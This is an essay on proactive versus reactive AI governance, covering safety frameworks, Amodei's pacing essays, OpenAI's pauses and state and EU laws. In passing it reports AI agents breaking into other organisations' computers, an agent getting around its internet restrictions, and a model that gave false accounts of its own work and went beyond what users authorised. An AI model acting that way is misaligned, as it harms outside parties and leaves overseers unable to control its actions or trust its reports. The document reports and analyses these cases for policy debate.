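In the 1990s the American government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their messages from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Kapoor and Narayanan recount this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. The danger was real, but officials underestimated how much everyone else would need encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan don't estimate how much harm the restrictions did.

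Companies can also adapt to a rule without removing the danger. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns that if a law puts strict duties on "high-risk" AI, a company may divide its system into parts that each fall outside the category. Paz offers no data on how often this happens. The categories may also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law treating all AI in insurance as high-risk would cover software that only reads scanned forms.

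The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI reported to the European Union's AI Office, was an early test of the new AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Legislators can revise the laws as incident reports come in, and Paz would also have regulators simulate companies' possible responses to a rule before it takes effect.

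### Protected companies and powerful officials

Suppose it costs $20 million to show that a model is safe. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $40 million would have to spend half its revenue. If start-ups give up, more people will depend on the same few models, and a single flaw can affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

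The obvious remedy is to exempt small developers, but the right threshold for the exemption changes as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Bernardi and colleagues report that two years later another company said it could match that performance for a tenth of the price. If a law applies only above a fixed amount of computation, small developers may eventually build dangerous models that it doesn't cover. If the threshold is a fixed level of capability instead, the law will eventually cover the small developers it was meant to exempt. Regulators therefore have to keep adjusting the threshold, or apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models of the day.

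Someone also has to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the power to make this decision would keep growing. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government might first license the largest models, then restrict models with published weights, and finally control what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

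The history they cite is mixed. American surveillance powers grew after terrorists began to use dynamite, but the government gave up its encryption controls, and Congress narrowed a 1995 bill on bomb-making instructions before passing it. Doing nothing also leaves power concentrated, because the executives of a few companies then make the decisions about the most capable models. A legislature can limit the danger by giving a regulator a specific power that expires unless renewed, and by letting companies challenge the regulator's decisions in court.

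### How a weak standard can reduce safety

A rule can also fail because it is too weak and applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a game-theoretic study published in PNAS in 2026. In their model, a "generalist" develops a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" adapts it for one field, such as health care. The regulator first announces minimum safety standards. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist decides how much to add. The two companies then sell the product and share the revenue.

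A scaled-up version of their simplest example, in which buyers care only about safety, shows how this works. Each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. Each point a company adds costs it more than the last, and a company that adds s points pays (s²/100) million dollars in total. Without regulation, each company stops at 25 points, because the next point would cost it more than the half-million dollars it would get back, so the product reaches 50.

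Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 49 points, one fewer than the product already has. The generalist realises that the specialist will have to reach 49 even if the generalist does nothing, so it stops investing in safety and the specialist does all the work.

| Minimum standard | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
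|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 49 for the final product | 0 | 49 | 49 | $24.5 million | $0.49 million |
| 100 for the final product | 29 | 71 | 100 | $41.4 million | $0 |
| 50 for the generalist, 100 for the final product | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

The specialist accepts this because a small profit is better than none. The loss of safety can be larger than one point. With these numbers, any standard between 37.5 and 50 makes the product less safe, and a standard of 38 reduces its safety to 38. A standard below 37.5 changes nothing. A standard of 100 for the final product doubles its safety, but the generalist takes all the profit.

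If the regulator also requires the generalist to reach 50, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each had been doing too little safety work, because it paid the full cost and got only half of the extra revenue. Both would have gained by agreeing to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement without a law to enforce it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that both companies can gain from standards slightly above the levels each would choose anyway, as long as work on safety doesn't make work on performance much cheaper or much more expensive. Much higher standards can remove the gain. In this example, requirements of 100 and 200 would leave both companies with no profit. Backfiring also persisted in a simulation of 49,686 games in which the companies could negotiate how to split the revenue.

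The model uses no data on real companies, and it mostly covers one generalist and one specialist with no competitors. It also assumes that buyers pay for safety. If they didn't, neither company would invest in it unless a law required it, and even a weak standard couldn't make the product less safe. A weak standard is therefore more likely to backfire for faults that affect customers, such as bad medical advice, than for dangers to outsiders, such as an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

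Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate only the uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are mostly right to focus on use, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it. That is a good reason not to make the developer responsible for every hospital's procedures. But developers can test their own models, and a law that places no duties on them may encourage them to leave the testing to hospitals.

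### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that even effective safety measures might be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk to improve her grip when she is four feet up. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which a fall would kill her, so it would be kinder not to give it to her.

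They apply the same reasoning to AI, in four premises.

1. A serious safety failure will happen. They suggest counting events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

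It follows that people shouldn't adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. They ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false, and they consider three kinds of reply.

An optimist denies that a serious failure is certain. To do so, the optimist has to believe that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because if safeguards only make disasters rarer, the longer wait makes the next one worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve this fast, because fallible people write and enforce the safeguards, and because near-perfect safety takes a precision that destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was very powerful.

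Someone who favours mitigation accepts that AI will fail but wants to limit the damage, like a person who puts a net under a mountain climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nets are fallible too, and that nobody can undo a death. They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. For example, if the mountain had handles, the climber would fall less often and could grab one on the way down, so she might be safer even though she climbed higher.

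Their third opponent, the holist, considers more than the first failure. People might learn from a serious accident, or AI's benefits might outweigh even a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village. They should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but doubt that AI resembles it, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones.

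The value of a safeguard depends heavily on what happens after the first failure. Suppose an AI disaster would kill 10,000 people this year and 20% more each year after that, and the chance of one is 50% a year. The first disaster would kill 12,500 people on average. If a safeguard halves the yearly chance to 25%, the first disaster would come later and kill 25,000 on average, as the argument predicts. But if development continues regardless of any disasters, the safeguard reduces the expected number of deaths over ten years from about 130,000 to 65,000.

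The argument therefore works only if an early failure stops AI development or sets it back a long way. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but a company whose AI causes an accident still has the model. People might halt AI development after a small disaster, but they might also repair one fault and carry on. It would be reckless to give up working safeguards in the hope that people would learn the right lesson, especially as tests can reveal many of the same faults without killing anyone. The argument is more convincing against a safeguard that hides a fault without correcting it, since people may then trust a dangerous system with increasingly important work.

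### Preparing for many kinds of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor offer resilience as an alternative to predicting particular disasters. They expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. American factories, for example, took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

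They also think experts will keep disagreeing about catastrophic risks, so governments should prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, whichever experts are right. This is a reason not to try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and a policy that depends on keeping models secret fails as soon as someone leaks one. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, likewise argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

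Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm occurs. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so restrictions on the model will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the later essay that slow adoption gives little protection against deliberate attacks, because criminals can use AI without the reorganisation a factory would need. They wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative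 process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Programs that search for software flaws have long outperformed unaided people, and anyone could download them. No government had to ban these programs, because defenders used them to repair their own systems. But this works only if people can make repairs as fast as AI finds flaws, and the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports fell far behind. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which are poorly defended.

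They also say that restricting the most capable models may gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. If a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix, a maintainer with a three-month head start could fix six. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could provide such a head start, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for the same reason. Briefly restricting access therefore works well alongside building resilience.

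Governments have nevertheless invested little in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on politics. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, whereas thousands of hospitals, schools and local agencies need money and expertise to defend themselves. They count it as an advantage that resilience costs AI companies nothing, but if taxpayers and hospitals pay for all of it, developers have less reason to make their models safe.

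### A city without power

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what to prepare. They trace harm from AI through five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI focus on the first two steps. "Adaptation" means reducing the harm at the other three, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them, or remedying their effects.

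One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Governments can make the attack harder by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and by detecting intruders early. The grid's operator can defend itself by using AI to find flaws before the terrorists do, and patching them. If the power goes out anyway, hospitals can switch to backup generators while engineers follow a plan they have practised for restarting the grid.

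The measures nearest the end of this sequence depend least on a correct forecast. An agreement to prosecute terrorists is useless if the attacker is an AI agent that escaped from a test, but a generator works equally well whether the agent or a storm cut the power. Forecasts still matter, because a hospital that expects a one-day outage may not store enough fuel for a week. Bernardi and colleagues also begin their method by identifying specific risks, and only then look for ways to adapt to them.

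### Does resilience count as proactive?

A hospital that buys a generator before its first power cut is proactive, as is a city that equips its fire brigade before its first lithium fire. The hospital is proactive even if it doesn't know what will cause the outage, because it has identified loss of power as the damage it wants to limit.

Resilience is therefore an alternative to one kind of proactive measure, in which a government predicts a particular harm and restricts the technology that might cause it. It is a good choice when the harm is limited but its cause is hard to foresee. It also avoids several drawbacks of early action, because a generator doesn't delay products or protect AI companies from competition, and it is still useful if the feared attack never happens.

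### Harm too large to recover from

Recovery depends on people and resources that have escaped the damage. A city restarts its grid with engineers, spare parts and fuel, and can ask its neighbours for help if it runs short. If an attack disables every grid on a continent, the neighbours need the same parts. Recovery would be impossible after human extinction. It would also be impossible if people survived but permanently lost control of their institutions to AI, because they could no longer carry out a recovery plan. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some smaller harms, such as mass unemployment that destabilises a society, could also become permanent if nobody stops them early.

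Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But AI developers learn about powerful systems partly by building them, which can add to the risk, whereas observing an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous.

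Some measures that promote resilience could make such a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor list several resilience measures that should help however AI develops, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition among regulators and the open release of models, but concede that these two might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Unlike a change in the number of regulators, however, the release of a model's weights can't be undone.

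## Where AI development stands

As of December 2026, the same AI companies anticipate some risks, react to others and accept others. They guard against biological weapons, although nobody is known to have made one with a model's help. They tightened control over their agents mainly after agents had broken into other organisations' computers. They study the jobs that AI may eliminate but do little to protect the people who hold them. Governments are just as inconsistent, and a single law may combine more than one of these approaches.

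Several of the main decisions of 2026 followed both an accident and a forecast of something worse, so it is sometimes hard to tell what prompted them.

### Safety frameworks and what became of them

Many developers of frontier AI set out their if-then commitments in safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since published their own, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these documents.

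Anthropic's framework has the longest record. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution against biological weapons. The company filtered requests and answers for dangerous content and tightened security around the model's weights. No attack had prompted these measures, which are among the clearest proactive steps any AI company has taken.

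With the same release, Anthropic fell short of a promise it made in 2023. It had said that by the time its models reached ASL-3, it would define the next level of danger, ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force in May 2025 described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but left out those tests. Anthropic, which had followed its own procedure, replied that it had replaced the 2023 wording in October 2024 and that its board has to approve such changes.

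Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed language describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That language had implied that Anthropic would otherwise pause. Anthropic also stopped promising security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing its models, and now only recommends it for the industry as a whole. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

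Anthropic acted on a forecast here too. The current version of the policy says that a careful developer might pause while reckless ones continued, and that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Anticipating a risk may therefore lead a company to promise less.

It is debatable how much the February change weakened Anthropic's conduct. The company kept all its existing safeguards and began to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. The old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to think that admitting the limits of a promise was better than leaving in place one the company wouldn't honour. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*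 that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

Williams and Freund are right if Anthropic would never have paused. But even a promise with an escape clause puts some pressure on a company to pause when pausing is most expensive. Williams and Freund acknowledge that a report admitting an unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a broken promise to pause.

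A framework can also leave out what a company does about a danger. The February version of Anthropic's framework no longer mentioned cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Anthropic was working on the danger outside its framework. It launched Project Glasswing in April and, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thinks the delay used up much of a lead of several months.

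### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic counts the automation of AI research as a danger because it could make all the other dangers develop faster. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for this danger that can be reached in two ways. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI is progressing at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

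Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of training. This multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it didn't think the model had reached the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The two statements are compatible because the safety document concerns a single model, while the filing concerns where the research is heading.

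Declaring that a threshold has been reached based on a forecast is a proactive step. It also gives some support to Anthropic's February argument that a company will avoid admitting it has reached a threshold if the admission forces it to stop. Once reaching the threshold no longer required a pause, Anthropic made the admission early. But it was also about to sell shares, and companies about to do so have legal reasons to disclose anything that might slow them down.

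The consequences of reaching this threshold are milder than under the old policy, when Anthropic would have had to explain in writing, at a lower threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now plans to finish several ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results after at least one outside expert has reviewed them. Anthropic only recommends stronger measures to the industry, including controls that would stop even a company's own chief executive from using its models to cause a catastrophe.

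### Amodei's two essays on pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for asking the whole AI industry to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, working as a group and sacrificing themselves for the group's success.

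Amodei acknowledges that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries about a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities. He thinks that within six to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the essay, he is therefore reacting to break-ins that agents had already carried out and anticipating a much larger attack.

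Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023. The models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or pursue a goal coherently, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave, and researchers could use an extra year or two to learn why. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down later rather than earlier, but it also means that Amodei couldn't make his case for acting early until models were already dangerous enough to study.

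The September plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* adds that the evaluators were to have the right to publish their findings without company censorship. The second step may need government help, because competitors that agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law.

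Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

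Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and more than 100 others are following, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers that few people can access. Small research projects continued during the delay in pretraining its next model.

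Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, as METR found, a six-week delay postpones as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, so that people have time to study each model before it is used to build the next.

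The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. When a new model is ready every month or two, a 14-day wait takes up between a quarter and half of the time between models. A 60-day wait would usually have kept each model out of such research until its successor was ready.

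The wait is proactive, since Amodei says that AI can't yet build its own successor without people. The training delay is harder to classify. It looks proactive about the theft of weights, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. It is less clearly proactive about alignment, because Anthropic had already found that its own models had broken into other organisations. Amodei had also written in September that every company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, so that attack was at least part of the background to the delay, even if it wasn't the immediate cause.

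### Replies to the essays

The blog Tech Trenches questions whether anyone outside Anthropic can confirm that there was a delay. Only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start training, only it will see the training begin, and it decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay was also not new on November 30, since the company had told investors on October 26 that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but that outsiders can't check the dates. They can't check the 14-day wait either. Anthropic draws the line between safety research and other research, and Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone outside would inspect the records.

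The delay did Anthropic little harm with investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Anthropic had also released new models in September and November. It is holding back some newer ones until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

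The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want AI companies to design their own supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what they would require of its rivals. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks tolerate those supervisors only because the government insists on them and can impose heavy fines.

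Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the money comes from Anthropic or its backers, the evaluators will hesitate to criticise the company. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. A government could solve much of this by paying the evaluators itself and giving them legal powers. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring evaluators, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

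Mowshowitz agrees with much of the November essay, including its proposals that federal law should let states go further and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He says evaluators are not getting all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. To comply with California's law, Anthropic wrote a document separate from its real policy, and a less scrupulous company could submit one unrelated to its conduct.

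Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every country and company. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would not apply if everyone paused. His other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and it is unclear how far these would lead him to oppose a universal pause.

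Opponents within the industry object to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also raised the familiar worry that rules protect large companies from newcomers. That worry seems less serious while the rules apply only to developers at or near the frontier. The complaint about officials is stronger, though Amodei says they should have to follow clear procedures before blocking a model.

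The blog Tech Trenches describes a leaked 37-page bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injury. It would also have overridden state rules on incident reports and outside evaluation. Two days after the first press report, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise the part about state laws. The November essay goes much further than this bill, but the waiting period the essay proposes has no draft law or sponsor yet, according to the blog.

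### OpenAI's halts and its proposed limits

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. In a separate decision that month, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

OpenAI acted proactively when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision caused a delay but kept a faulty model away from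 customers. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The pause is closer to the reactive stance because it came after months of real break-ins by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI introduced its new monitoring, which should flag strange behaviour within 15 minutes, in response to that whole series. SMARTmania reports that after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI also suspended training of its largest planned model and locked away the weights of the model responsible. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* attributes the pause to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access and used a public chatbot. This unauthorised use seems to have hurt nobody, so the pause could also be called a proactive response to a near miss.

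On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve.

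To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. For a text of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5.

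Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute once everyone has agreed on the text, but it doesn't measure how well an agent uses its knowledge. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would be unfortunate, since reward hacking comes from this kind of training.

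The proposal is proactive in form, because a measurement would trigger the safeguards, but so far OpenAI has only published its own perplexity figures. As Tech Trenches points out, the proposal sets no number or timetable and names nobody to enforce it.

Google's position is the least clear. Google DeepMind supported the September call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. It also reports that a Google manager had spoken of early signs that AI was improving itself. There is no public sign that Google slowed down, though frequent releases don't prove that it skipped any safety work.

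### State and European laws

American states have gone further than the federal government. Three of them have passed laws on frontier AI, and each law imposes some duties before any harm occurs and others after it.

| Law | Before harm | After harm | Applies to | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations to train a model; frameworks only above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
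| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Report incidents | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the New York figures and reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require such audits. An audit adds a lot to a published framework, because the framework contains only the company's promises. California also protects employees who report dangers, which can help before or after harm occurs.

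California's legislators were proactive overall, since they passed SB 53 in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. But the law's clause on incidents is reactive. Such clauses work better if they include near misses, and this one may exclude the events most useful to study. It recognises four kinds of critical incident. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to do harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test environment, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report it.

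The European Union's AI Act covers AI models and their uses. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The code of practice that explains the duties gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

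The 2026 amendments postponed another part of the Act, the required safeguards for high-risk uses such as software that selects job applicants. Most of these duties were due in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028. Until then, people treated unfairly through the use of such systems have to rely mostly on older discrimination laws, which apply after the harm has occurred. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it moves Europe closer to the reactive stance on these uses for another year or more.

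### The American federal government and China

The federal government has mostly taken the non-reactive stance toward frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. According to Axios, the White House and its allies in Congress renewed an effort in June 2026 to block state AI laws. Blocking those laws would have removed rules made in advance, and an earlier attempt in 2025 offered no federal rules in their place. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

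The government has since taken a small step with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the companies that recommends measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Its aim is proactive, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty, so only the companies' conduct over the next year or two will show whether it changed anything.

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superhuman AI and suspend work on advanced models until a new federal regulator exists. According to SMARTmania, companies that evade the ban could be dissolved and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is meant to prevent harm in advance, whereas the Senate hearing on "rogue" agents planned for the end of September was a response to the break-ins. Lotz expects pressure for restrictions to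 grow as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

Courts may act sooner than Congress. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and later asked the court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Lawsuits are usually reactive, but such an order would protect people from models that nobody has used yet.

China's part in any slowdown is still small. Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is for reporting incidents that have already begun, but the two governments are creating it before a disaster forces them to. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). These controls may limit what leaves China, but they don't slow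 Chinese developers at home.

Whether American companies can slow down alone and stay ahead of China depends on the size of their lead, which Amodei puts at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if all the American companies delayed and the Chinese ones didn't. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Amodei would protect it by tightening controls on chip exports to China.

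### Six risks compared

Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, so the stance toward familiar harms depends less on them. In the case of copyright, AI companies accepted the risk of being sued when they trained their models on other people's work, and governments and authors have reacted. Courts are now deciding whether that training was legal. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that two California judges found such training to be fair use in 2025, although one of them said that it will often be illegal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a separate dispute over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

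Companies and legislators have also responded to chatbots' harm to users after it occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a publicly released update that made ChatGPT agree with almost anything its users said. Legislators began to write liability laws after deaths such as the one that led to the Character.AI lawsuit.

Job losses have prompted the least action. Amodei names serious economic disruption as one of AI's main risks, and Anthropic has published research on how it might happen. But none of the five principles he proposes for legislation addresses it, and research alone doesn't make a company's stance proactive. Anthropic might answer that governments are responsible for employment and that mass unemployment hasn't happened yet.

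| Risk | Prevailing stance | Evidence | Where people may disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
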